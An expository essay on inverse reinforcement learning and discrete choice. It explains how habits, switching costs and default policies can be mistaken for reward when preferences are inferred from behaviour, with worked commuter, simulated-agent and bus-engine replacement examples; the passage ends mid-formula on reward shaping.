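# Recovering reward functions from the choices of habitual agents

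## Reward weights, choices and habits

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent values from a record of its behaviour. The name comes from machine learning, but economists have worked on much the same problem since the 1970s as discrete choice, with shoppers, workers and travellers as the agents. Analysts in both fields usually assume that the better an option is for the agent, the more often the agent chooses it.

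A commuter drives to work along the river every day, although a highway would also get her there. The river road may be the best one for her, or she may take it because she took it yesterday. Both could be true, and her record looks the same either way. The difference shows up when something changes, for example when the city closes the river road for a month. If that road really is best for her, she loses something every morning and goes back as soon as it reopens. If only repetition kept her there, she may lose nothing, and by the end of the month she may well have a new habit.

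### What a reward function is for

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as today's toll and traffic. An *action* is one of the options available in that state, here a choice of road. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. The *reward* is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten days away is worth about 60% as much as the same reward today. The *value* of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the agent can expect afterwards. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Econometricians call these conditional choice probabilities.

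"Markov" means that the past matters only through the present state. So if yesterday's road affects today's choice, the state has to include yesterday's road, which analysts can easily leave out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity models by Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), lists omitted memory and habitual plans among the things that can violate the Markov condition.

Most analysts write the reward as a weighted sum, r = w·f. The features f describe an outcome (minutes, tolls, hills), and the weights w set how much each feature counts. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a helicopter controller whose designers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights.

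Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward from a policy, or from a sample of recorded states and choices (the *demonstrations*), whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy for a given reward. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in a short conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), partly with models of human and animal behaviour in mind. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

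How accurate a recovered reward function needs to be depends on its use, and imitation requires the least accuracy. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. To imitate the commuter, a machine only has to take the river road when she would.

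Predicting choices in new conditions takes more than a policy, which only lists what an agent does in situations she has already met. It has no entry for a bridge that opens next year, but a reward function can still rank the new route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a case from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the rate had hardly varied, past data didn't directly show what a cut would do, so economists estimated what Danish car owners value and simulated their choices under other taxes. The paper also cites work showing that some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data, so they don't require the exact reward.

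Judging welfare is the most demanding use of a recovered reward function. The Danish study concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off. That conclusion depends on the reward itself, so it fails if part of what the analyst called reward was inertia. The same worry applies to a route-preference function that, according to Rawat and Rust, engineers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The function improved the recommended routes by 16–24% on the engineers' measure, but to the extent that those drivers took their usual roads out of habit, it would overstate how much they liked those roads.

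### From reward to choice

Suppose the commuter cares about two features, with weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar of toll. The highway takes 20 minutes and costs $2, so its reward is −2 − 1 = −3. The river road takes 25 minutes and is free, so its reward is −2.5. A perfect maximiser would take the river road every day. People are less consistent, and if a model gives the highway zero probability, a single highway trip makes the likelihood of her observed choices zero.

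The usual repair is to assume that she is *Boltzmann-rational*:

P(a) = exp(λ w·f(a)) / Σ exp(λ w·f(b))

The sum runs over all the options b. The number λ is her *precision*. At λ = 0 she chooses uniformly at random, and when λ is large she almost always takes the best option. (When today's choice affects tomorrow's options, the full value of the action replaces w·f.) With λ = 2, she takes the river road with probability exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−6)), or about 73%.

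Economists derive the same formula by assuming that she makes no mistakes. Each morning every road gets a bonus or penalty that she knows about and the analyst doesn't, perhaps because she needs petrol or wants to look at the water. She takes the road with the highest total. Suppose these bonuses and penalties are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with scale σ. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, so the chance that she takes the river road is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5/σ)), where 0.5 is its lead in reward. At σ = 0.5 this is again 73%. The general formula, the *conditional logit*, goes back to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work and is the Boltzmann formula with λ = 1/σ. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence for sequential problems with any finite number of actions and concludes that no record of states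 and choices could distinguish the two explanations.

The two explanations differ a good deal on welfare, though. If the commuter's choices are noisy, then on 27% of mornings she takes the worse road and gives up half a unit of reward, which at her weights is worth a dollar. If she has unseen tastes, the highway is the better road on those mornings and she gives up nothing.

IRL arrived at the formula in a third way. Ng and Russell's early method chose a reward under which the demonstrated policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin, which suits a flawless expert better than a real driver. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method for noisy driving data. It requires the model's routes to match the demonstrated ones on average, in quantities such as travel time and tolls. Among all the distributions over routes that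 do so, it selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. The solution is again an exponential formula, and the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the match. The same group trained a related model, presented in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, on more than 100,000 miles of routes driven by 25 taxi drivers.

### What choices can and cannot identify

An analyst who wants the weights back from the choices can take the logarithm of the odds:

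log( P(river) / P(highway) ) = λ w·( f(river) − f(highway) )

In the example, the log odds of taking the river road are 1. If the toll rises by a dollar to $3, the commuter takes the river road on 88% of days and the log odds rise to 2, so one dollar changes them by 1. If the toll stays the same but roadworks add five minutes to the river road, she splits her trips evenly and the log odds fall to 0, so five minutes also change them by 1. With enough variation of this kind, the analyst recovers reward weights of −0.2 per minute and −1 per dollar.

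Those numbers are the products λ × w, and static choices can't separate λ from w. Doubling both weights and halving λ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a careful commuter with mild preferences can be indistinguishable from a careless one with strong preferences. The ratio of the weights can still be recovered because λ cancels. In this example, the commuter trades five minutes for a dollar, which values her time at $12 an hour.

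The second gap is that her choices between roads don't show whether she enjoys driving or dreads it. Adding 10 to the reward of every road multiplies the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by the same factor, exp(10λ), which cancels. Analysts usually deal with both gaps by convention, setting λ to 1 and fixing the reward of one option at zero as an *anchor*. This is harmless for predicting which road she takes, but it doesn't justify comparing her happiness with her neighbour's.

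A quantity is *identified* if, given the model, unlimited data would determine it uniquely. It is *partially identified* if the data would only narrow it down to a set of possible values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from *observationally equivalent* models, which predict exactly the same data.

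More data reduces sampling error but cannot separate λ from w. From ten mornings, an analyst would estimate the commuter's 73% with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. From a thousand mornings, the error would be 1.4 points. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a simulated sequential problem with no sampling error, in which a program was given the agent's complete policy and the exact transition probabilities. The program found a reward function that was wrong, even though its policy came close to the true one. Sequential problems have this extra ambiguity because reward now and reward later can substitute for each other.

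How much the choices reveal about the reward weights also depends on the *behavioural model*, the assumption about how reward turns into choices. If the agent is a perfect maximiser, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can exclude this reward. If the commuter is Boltzmann-rational, with zero reward she would take each road half the time, so her choosing one road 73% of the time rules it out. The assumption about noise therefore helps to identify the weights when it is true. If it is *misspecified*, meaning that the agent really chooses in some other way, the analyst still gets a set of weights, but they may be wrong.

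### Persistence and its causes

*Persistence* is the tendency to repeat an earlier choice, whatever the cause. The commuter shows it if she is more likely to take the river road on Tuesday when she took it on Monday than when she didn't. Persistence can have several quite different causes.

She may have a *habit* of turning left out of the drive without thinking, where each left turn makes the next more likely, whatever the road is like that day. A *tradition* works over longer periods or through other people. For example, she takes the coast road on the first Friday of every August because she did so last August, or because everyone at her firm does. A *switching cost* is a real loss from changing. If the highway requires a $15 toll tag that she doesn't own, staying on the river road saves her $15, and this saving belongs in her reward.

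Economists use *state dependence* to mean any causal effect of past choices on present ones, including habits and switching costs. One could test for it by tossing a coin on Monday to decide which road she takes. If the result affects which road she takes on Tuesday, there is state dependence.

*Unobserved heterogeneity* produces repetition with no such effect. Suppose one commuter loves the river and takes the river road rather than the highway on 90% of days, while her neighbour gets carsick on the bends and takes it on 10%. Neither commuter's choice depends on the previous day's. An analyst who pools their records will still see what looks like a strong habit, because the river road is chosen on 82% of days that follow a river day and only 18% of days that follow a highway day.

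The simplest model of persistence adds one term to the logit. The value of action a becomes

λ w·f(a) + κ if the agent chose a last time, and λ w·f(a) otherwise,

and the choice probabilities follow from the exponential formula as before. The coefficient κ is on the same scale as λ w·f. In the running example a dollar is worth 1, so κ = 2 means that the commuter acts as though changing roads cost her $2. Whether she would really lose $2 depends on why she persists: with a switching cost she would, with a habit she wouldn't.

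With the original toll and times, the river road leads by 1. If κ = 2, the log odds that she takes it are 1 + 2 = 3 after a river day, a probability of 95%, and 1 − 2 = −1 after a highway day, a probability of 27%. In the long run she takes the river road on 85% of days. An analyst who ignores yesterday's road and fits the plain logit to that 85% gets log odds of 1.7, which overstates the road's advantage by about 70%. An analyst who includes yesterday's road can recover both the payoff lead of 1, which is the average of 3 and −1, and κ, which is half the difference between them.

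This works only because the record includes both mornings after river days and mornings after highway days. For the commuter who drives along the river every day, every morning follows a river day, so the analyst can learn only the sum of the payoff lead and κ. If that sum is 3, her choices fit a lead of 3 with no persistence (κ = 0), a lead of 1 with κ = 2, and a lead of −1 with κ = 4 equally well. In the last case, the highway is the better road for her.

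## A simulated agent that only repeats itself

Nobody can check whether a real commuter keeps taking the river road out of habit or for the view, but a programmer knows why a simulated agent makes its choices, because she wrote the rule. Suppose a thousand simulated agents each choose between two options, A and B, ten times. One option gives one more unit of reward than the other, and between consecutive choices there is a 5% chance that the two rewards swap. Each agent takes the better option on its first choice. After that, it ignores the rewards, repeating its previous choice with probability 0.95 and switching with probability 0.05.

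An analyst gets the full record of choices and payoffs, but not the rule the agents follow. If she assumes the agents are Boltzmann-rational, she will conclude that they respond to payoffs about as strongly as a commuter who compares two roads every morning.

### Ten choices by hand

Call a choice a match if it takes the option that is better at the time, and number the choices from 0. A match carries over to the next choice if neither the agent nor the payoffs switch, or if both do, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. A mismatch turns into a match with probability 0.095. So if m(t) is the chance that choice t matches,

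m(t+1) = 0.905 m(t) + 0.095 (1 − m(t)) = 0.095 + 0.81 m(t)

A chance of one half reproduces itself in this equation, and any distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 0.81 at each step. Since the first choice always matches, m(0) = 1 and

m(t) = 1/2 + 1/2 · (0.81)^t

That gives 91% for the second choice, 67% for the sixth and 58% for the tenth. The average over all ten is 73.1%.

A logit without a persistence term has only one parameter to fit here, the payoff weight λw. The best fit makes the predicted share of matches equal the observed share, so the analyst estimates λw as ln(0.731/0.269), or about 1.0. With 10,000 choices, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.02. Adding more agents would shrink the standard error, but the estimate would still be wrong.

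Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. The analyst left out the last choice, which drives the present one. The last choice also tends to agree with the present payoffs, because it traces back to a choice based on the payoffs, and they haven't changed much since. She therefore attributes the effect of the habit to the payoffs. The size of the error depends on how long the record is and how slowly the payoffs change, even though the habit is the same in every row below.

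| Choices per agent | Chance of a swap at each step | Share of matches | Payoff weight without a persistence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 5% | 63% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 5% | 53% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0% | 83% | 1.56 |
| 10 | 50% | 55% | 0.20 |

Longer records help because the influence of the first choice fades, and fast-changing payoffs help because they break the link between old payoffs and new ones. An analyst with short records from a stable environment has neither advantage. Tran and colleagues warn of a related problem in travel data, where a flexible reward function can absorb the effects of congestion or of a missing option.

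### Adding the last choice

The repair is to drop the first choice, which has no predecessor, and to add the last choice to the logit as a regressor, coded +1 for A and −1 for B. (Dropping the first choice isn't enough by itself: without the extra regressor, the other nine still give a payoff weight of 0.85.)

A thousand agents make 9,000 later choices. The option that the agent took last time is now the better one in about 6,500 of these and the worse one in the other 2,500 or so. The agent repeats its last choice 95% of the time in both cases, so the log odds of repeating are always ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. In the logit, these log odds equal κ + λw when the payoffs favour repeating and κ − λw when they favour switching. The only solution is λw = 0 and κ ≈ 2.94, which is the rule in the program.

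A payoff weight of 0 correctly describes the nine later choices, but it would be an odd description of what the agents want. Every agent took the better option in its first choice, the only time it compared the options, and the regression had to discard that choice. An analyst who wants to judge whether these agents are well off should probably give the first choice more weight than the nine that followed.

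### One long record

If the agents make their first choice at random, the chance of a match is one half at every choice. Over many agents, even the logit without a persistence term therefore gives a payoff weight of 0.

The trouble comes back if the analyst has a single agent and a long record, say of 1,000 choices. The agent stays with one option for 20 choices on average, and the payoffs favour one option for 20 choices on average. Whether the two agree therefore depends on a fairly small number of long overlaps. If the agent matches now, it will probably match next time as well: the correlation between successive matches is 0.81, and between matches k steps apart it is (0.81)^k. In a long series with correlations of this form, the variance of the average exceeds the variance for independent choices by a factor of

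(1 + 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 9.5

The naive standard error is too small by a factor of about 3.1, the square root of 9.5. The analyst thinks the standard error of her payoff weight is 0.06, but it is about 0.20, and her 1,000 choices contain as much information about the weight as 105 independent ones would. At the 5% level, she will find a statistically significant payoff weight, positive or negative, in about 53% of such records.

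The same arithmetic has caused a dispute in neuroscience. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of any task. They then applied a standard test for neurons that encode the value of an option. Slightly fewer than 10% should have passed by chance, because the test looks at two options at the 5% level, but 42% passed, the same share as among simulated neurons that did encode a value. They also reanalysed real recordings from the basal ganglia with a method that avoids the problem, and did not find neurons that encode value. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later reanalysis, also allowed for the correlation between trials and confirmed value signals in most of the brain regions that earlier work had tested.

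Neuroscientists have remedies that also apply to choices. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* describes simulating new sessions to see how strong a correlation arises by chance. For the simulated agent, the analyst would generate thousands of new payoff histories with a 5% chance of a swap at each step, pair each one with the agent's actual choices and refit the weight. If her original estimate falls well within the range of the refitted weights, she has no evidence that payoffs matter. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* uses another remedy, comparing changes from one trial to the next, which removes most of the slow drift.

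Adding the last choice to the logit works here too. Given the last choice, each new choice has a 5% chance of being a switch and doesn't depend on earlier ones, so the usual standard error formula is valid again. It gives a standard error of about 0.15 for the payoff weight.

### Records that fit both explanations

So far we have assumed that the analyst had the right variables and that they varied. Suppose instead that the payoffs never swap and the agents never switch options. If an agent's first choice was the better option, the better option is always the one it took last time. As with the commuter who never leaves the river road, the analyst cannot distinguish an agent that checks the payoffs every time from one that never checks them again, however much of this data they have.

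This deadlock requires both conditions. If the payoffs never swap but the agents occasionally stray, the analyst can tell them apart by what they do next. A payoff-seeking agent usually goes straight back to the better option, while a habitual one tends to stay where it has landed, for 20 choices on average if it repeats with probability 0.95. If the payoffs do swap and an agent still never switches, the analyst can rule out pure payoff-seeking, but can't tell from the record whether the agent has a habit or a lasting preference for that option.

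An analyst who sees the choices but not the payoffs can also make the opposite mistake, attributing habits to an agent that has none and always takes the better option. The payoffs swap with probability 0.05, so this agent switches with the same probability. If A and B are equally likely to be better at the start, every sequence of choices is exactly as likely as it is for the agents that ignore payoffs after their first choice. The analyst will therefore estimate κ = 2.94.

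The economists' derivation of the logit doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that whatever she can't see is drawn afresh at every choice. A hidden payoff that lasts for 20 choices violates that assumption, and the persistence term absorbs its effect.

Noise in the agent's choices would give the analyst a clue that a payoff drives them. If the agent takes the better option only 90% of the time, it repeats its last choice 79% of the time, and she estimates κ at about 1.3. A simple habit of that strength would make a choice match the one two steps earlier 67% of the time, but the payoff-driven agent's choices match 76% of the time, because a mistake doesn't change the hidden payoff. A habit that reaches back over several choices could produce the same pattern, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

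A third possibility is an agent who would follow the payoffs if she could observe them without a penalty. In *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2017) analysed an agent who gives up some payoff to get information, in proportion to how much it reduces her uncertainty. In their simplest example, she makes two choices and earns 1 each time she picks the right option. If the chance that the right option changes between choices is below about 0.16, her best plan is to gather information once, before the first choice, and then repeat that choice whatever happens. Steiner and colleagues note that an observer who saw both the payoffs and the choices might think she prefers not to switch. She is also right more often on the first choice than on the second.

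This is close to the behaviour of the thousand agents with the good first choice, whose options swap only 5% of the time. So the rule that looked like a mindless habit may be roughly what a sensible agent does when checking takes a lot of effort. Changing the environment so that the right option on the second occasion was unrelated to the first would help to tell the two apart. The agent in the example would then gather information again and switch half the time, while the simulated agents would still repeat 95% of their choices.

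### Reward and default policy

The confusion between habit and reward doesn't depend on having two options or on the number 0.95. Let d(a|s) be an agent's *default policy*, the action probabilities that it falls back on when it ignores payoffs, and let Q(s,a) be the value of action a in state s. Suppose that the agent's actual policy is

π(a|s) = d(a|s) exp(λQ(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the default is uniform, this is the ordinary Boltzmann formula. If the default repeats the last choice with probability 0.95, it is the logit with κ = 2.94.

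One way to arrive at this formula is to imagine an agent that wants high value but pays for departing from its default. The charge is 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/d) under the policy π that the agent adopts. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, gives the short proof. For any candidate policy q, expected value minus the charge equals

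(1/λ) · [ log Z(s) − KL(q‖π) ]

with π as in the formula above. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π is the unique best policy. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) sets up the same kind of objective with a default that can depend on the whole history of states and actions, which leaves room for a habit.

In economics, Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that an agent who loses utility in proportion to the uncertainty she removes by gathering information will choose with probabilities of exactly this form. Her default is how often she takes each option on average, before she learns anything about today's payoffs. An agent that limits the complexity of its policy follows the same kind of formula.

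Now take logarithms:

log π(a|s) = λQ(s,a) + log d(a|s) − log Z(s)

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Unlimited demonstrations give the analyst the left-hand side, but they don't tell her how to divide it between λQ and log d. She can add any function h(s,a) to λQ, subtract it from log d, and rescale the new default so that its probabilities sum to 1. The rescaling only changes Z(s), so every choice probability stays the same and the two descriptions are observationally equivalent.

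An analyst can attribute all of the agent's behavior to habit or all of it to reward. If Q is zero everywhere and the default is the observed policy π, the model explains the behavior entirely by habit. If the default is uniform, the model explains it entirely by reward. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) point out that the log of the observed policy is a reward that works in this second case. Setting r(s,a) = log π(a|s) and λ = 1 reproduces the policy even if the agent plans ahead. In the sequential version of the Boltzmann model, the value of a state is the log of the sum of exp(Q) over its actions. With this reward, that sum is the total of the choice probabilities, which is 1, so every state has a value of 0 and planning ahead doesn't change the agent's choices.

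For the simulated habit, this recipe gives a reward of log 0.95 = −0.05 for repeating and log 0.05 = −3.00 for switching. A Boltzmann-rational agent with that reward and no habit behaves just like the program after its first choice.

The relabelling matters as soon as someone uses the reward. van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log policy gives correct differences in value between policies even when the reward itself remains unknown, but only for agents that follow the Boltzmann model with no default of their own. Suppose an analyst applies this result to the simulated habit and compares always repeating with always taking the better option. Under the log-policy reward, the agent that always repeats earns −0.05 per choice. The agent that follows the payoffs has to switch 5% of the time, so it earns about −0.20. The analyst would conclude that the agent strongly dislikes switching and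 advise against following the payoffs.

Predictions can go wrong too. Suppose an analyst has only a record of choices, 95% of them repeats, and wants to predict the effect of a subsidy for switching worth one unit on the logit scale. Suppose also that the agent considers only the present choice. If the agent repeats out of a habit that ignores payoffs, it still switches 5% of the time. If it repeats because of a real switching cost of 2.94, the switching rate rises to about 12.5%. If it repeats because information is costly, the rate should rise further, because Steiner and colleagues show that the default itself moves. As switching becomes more common, the agent becomes more inclined to switch before gathering information, which makes switching more common still.

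They apply this to a well-known study of migration by Kennan and Walker (2011), who inferred surprisingly large moving costs from how rarely people moved. If people also have to find out about wages elsewhere, part of that estimated cost is really a tendency to stay by default, and a subsidy for moving would have a larger effect than the original model predicts.

### What would separate them

The simplest remedy is to know the default. Subtracting log d from log π leaves λQ, up to a constant in each state. Suppose that an agent's default repeats the last choice with probability 0.95 and that its payoff weight is 2. When the other option is better, it switches only 28% of the time. An analyst who assumed a uniform default would conclude from those occasions that it prefers the worse option. An analyst who knows the default compares 28% with 5% and 72% with 95%:

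log(0.28/0.05) − log(0.72/0.95) ≈ 2

and recovers the right weight. Defaults are seldom available for people, but for a fine-tuned language model the model before fine-tuning can serve as one, as in the method of Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*.

In Steiner and colleagues' theory, the analyst can calculate the default from the data, because it equals the average frequency of each action after each history. This equality holds only if the agent chose its default to suit its environment. A habit left over from an earlier environment may not suit the current one, and the subtraction would then remove the wrong amount.

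The analyst can identify λw without a known default if the payoffs vary in ways that past choices don't determine, so that she sees the same history followed by different payoffs. She also has to assume that the default depends on the history and not on today's payoffs. Any change in the log odds between two occasions with the same history must then come from λw. Without that assumption, the default could change along with the payoffs, and the ambiguity from moving h would return.

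Such variation also reveals a wrong guess about the default. Suppose the analyst assumes that the default of the earlier agent, whose payoff weight is 2, repeats with probability 0.90. She would calculate a payoff weight of 1.25 from the occasions when the other option is better, and 2.75 from the occasions when the last option is still better. These estimates would agree if her guess were right. Their average is the true weight of 2, and half the gap between them is the amount by which she has underestimated κ.

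Another check is to give the options equal payoffs. The payoff terms then cancel, leaving the default's odds. Matějka and McKay turn this into a test of the formula itself. If two actions both lead to a mug on one occasion and both lead to a pen on another, the ratio between their choice probabilities should be the same on both occasions. It needn't be one to one, because the default may favour one of the actions. They also require that the ratio between two actions' probabilities stay fixed when only the payoff of a third action changes. If the agent sometimes takes each of at least three actions, its choice probabilities meet both conditions exactly when they are proportional to a default times the exponential of a payoff.

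In a sequential problem, an analyst who knows λQ still needs the transition probabilities, the discount factor and an anchor to recover the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues use a broad version of the anchor, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

No amount of payoff variation can separate a habit from a reward term that depends only on the last choice, such as the price of the commuter's toll tag, because both enter the log odds in the same place. By varying the tolls and the traffic, the analyst can learn how much the commuter cares about money and time, and how strongly she persists, but κ will still combine the price of the tag with the habit. Separating them requires a change in the switching cost itself. For example, if the city gives away toll tags, the price drops out of κ and the habit remains.

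## A bus company's engine replacements

Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided every month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Unlike the commuter and the simulated agents, he couldn't compare his options by today's payoff alone, because an old engine costs more to maintain and may fail with passengers on board, while a new one is a large expense today that pays off over several years. The economist John Rust, who later co-wrote the survey with Rawat, modelled these decisions in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), which became the textbook case of dynamic discrete choice.

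Rust assumed that Zurcher planned ahead, and inferred the costs of running and replacing an engine from Zurcher's replacement decisions. The same calculation would have produced a set of costs even if Zurcher was following a routine.

### Rust's data and model

Rust had monthly odometer readings and replacement dates from December 1974 to May 1985. He estimated his main model on 104 buses, which gave him 8,156 monthly decisions but only 60 replacements. The replacements came at an average of about 200,000 miles in one group of buses and 257,000 in another.

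The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. The cost of keeping the engine rises linearly with mileage. Replacing it costs a fixed amount and resets the mileage to zero. Each option also gets a monthly Gumbel shock, which stands for whatever Zurcher knew and Rust didn't, such as a strange noise or an idle mechanic. Rust measured all costs in units of these shocks, which sets λ = 1. He estimated the transition probabilities from the odometer readings. In a typical month, a bus moved up one step with probability 0.64 and stayed in the same step with probability 0.35.

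Rust's program started with a guess at the costs and solved the planning problem for a manager who faced them. It then calculated how likely this manager would have been to make Zurcher's choices, and adjusted the guess until that likelihood was as high as possible. Rust couldn't estimate the discount factor precisely, so he fixed it at 0.9999 a month. For comparison, he fitted a model of a myopic manager (γ = 0), who considers only the current month. The dollar figures below assume, for illustration, that a new engine costs $8,000.

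| | Forward-looking (γ = 0.9999) | Myopic (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a replacement | 9.76 | 7.31 |
| Extra monthly cost per 5,000 miles | 0.0026 | 0.070 |
| Extra monthly cost at 250,000 miles, in dollars | about $110 | about $3,850 |
| Log likelihood | −6,055.3 | −6,061.6 |

The forward-looking model fits better. Twice the difference in log likelihood is 12.8, and if Zurcher had been myopic, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples. The forward-looking model's cost estimates are also more plausible. A myopic manager weighs the whole price of an engine against a single month of savings, so the myopic model can explain why he ever replaces one only if running costs are enormous.

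But this comparison assumes that costs rise linearly. Rust also tried curved cost functions, and with a cubic one the gap in fit almost disappeared. The 12.8 is therefore evidence against a myopic manager with linear costs, but much weaker evidence about whether Zurcher planned.

### Recovering costs from a routine

Suppose Zurcher replaces engines by routine. Each month he replaces an engine with a probability that depends only on its mileage: 0.07% for a new engine, 2.2% at 250,000 miles and 16% at 400,000. These are the probabilities in Rust's fitted myopic model. He took the routine over from his predecessor and has never weighed a repair bill against the price of an engine. In the terms of the last section, he has only a default policy.

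An analyst who assumes that he is a Boltzmann-rational planner can still find costs that explain his choices exactly. Under her assumption, the value of an action is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s before the month's shocks are known,

V(s) = (1/λ) log Σ exp(λQ(s,b))

and the choice probabilities are

π(a|s) = exp( λ(Q(s,a) − V(s)) )

She knows π and the transition probabilities from the record, and she has fixed λ and γ. As with the commuter's two roads, the log odds give her a difference in value:

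log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = λ( Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) )

Differences aren't enough, because she needs the level of V to separate today's reward from tomorrow's. So she picks an anchor action b and assumes that she knows its reward in every state, say g(s). Rearranging the formula for π(b|s) gives

V(s) = g(s) + γ E[V(s′) | s,b] − (1/λ) log π(b|s)

V appears on both sides, but the equation is linear and there is one for each state, so she can solve them together. Because γ is below 1, there is only one solution. The same rearrangement for any other action then gives its reward:

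r(s,a) = (1/λ) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

Replacement is the natural anchor for the bus company, since the price of a new engine doesn't depend on how worn the old one is. If the analyst also measures running costs relative to those of a new engine, the routine implies a replacement cost of 7.31 for any discount factor. This is because replacing an engine with no miles on it doesn't change the future, so the log odds of doing it depend only on the replacement cost.

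The implied running costs, however, depend heavily on γ. With an $8,000 engine and γ = 0, the routine implies an extra monthly cost of about $3,850 at 250,000 miles and $6,160 at 400,000 miles. With γ = 0.9999, those costs fall to about $25 and $195. Both sets of costs reproduce every replacement probability exactly, so the forward-looking model loses its advantage when the cost function is flexible.

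Workshop invoices would help here. If they matched the costs estimated with γ = 0.9999, that would be a strange coincidence for a man who never looked at costs, unless whoever designed his routine had looked at them.

### One reward for every anchor

The derivation only requires the policy to have *full support*, meaning that every probability is above zero, so that the logarithms exist. The policy doesn't have to come from a planner. With λ fixed, every full-support policy, including a pure habit, therefore has exactly one reward that rationalises it for each choice of anchor and discount factor.

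Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved the general version in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For any policy with full support and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal for the Boltzmann-rational planner with v as the value function. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state, which an anchor fixes.

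In a smaller example that can be worked by hand, an agent chooses repeatedly between A and B, and the state is its last choice. The agent repeats that choice with probability 0.9, whatever the payoffs. The analyst sets λ = 1 and fixes the reward for B at 0 in both states.

If she assumes γ = 0, the reward for A is the log odds of choosing it, which are ln 9 = +2.20 after A and −2.20 after B.

If she assumes γ = 0.9, she has to solve for V first. Choosing B leads to state B, so the anchor equations are

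V(B) = 0.9 V(B) − ln 0.9, which gives V(B) = 1.05

V(A) = 0.9 V(B) − ln 0.1, which gives V(A) = 3.25

The reward for A is then

after A: ln 0.9 + 3.25 − 0.9 × 3.25 = +0.22

after B: ln 0.1 + 1.05 − 0.9 × 3.25 = −4.17

For any discount factor γ, the two rewards are 2.20(1 − γ) and −2.20(1 + γ). With γ = 0, the analyst would say that the agent likes A when it already has A and dislikes it otherwise. With γ = 0.9, she would say that getting into A is very unpleasant and staying there is slightly pleasant, but the program that generated the choices contains neither set of preferences.

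Both rewards predict the same behaviour as long as the environment stays the same. Changing how the state is set can separate them. The state is the option already in place each morning, which so far has always been the previous day's choice. If a nightly coin toss sets it instead, today's choice no longer affects tomorrow, so a planner would follow only today's reward. The table gives the predictions for four combinations of anchor and discount factor, all of which fit the original 90% exactly.

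| Anchor | γ | Rewards of A and B with A in place | Rewards of A and B with B in place | Chance of choosing A with A in place | Chance of choosing A with B in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is worth 0 | 0 | +2.20 and 0 | −2.20 and 0 | 90% | 10% |
| B is worth 0 | 0.9 | +0.22 and 0 | −4.17 and 0 | 55% | 1.5% |
| A is worth 0 | 0.9 | 0 and −4.17 | 0 and +0.22 | 98% | 45% |
| A and B average 0 | 0.9 | +1.10 and −1.10 | −1.10 and +1.10 | 90% | 10% |

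With γ = 0.9 and A in place, the analyst could predict 55%, 90% or 98%, depending only on the anchor. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known reward for one action "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor can make the predictions inaccurate even though the fit is still perfect.

### Moving reward through time

The three rows with γ = 0.9 differ by a transformation that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They called it *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function h of the state and replace the reward by

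r(s,a) + γ E[h(s′) | s,a] − h(s)

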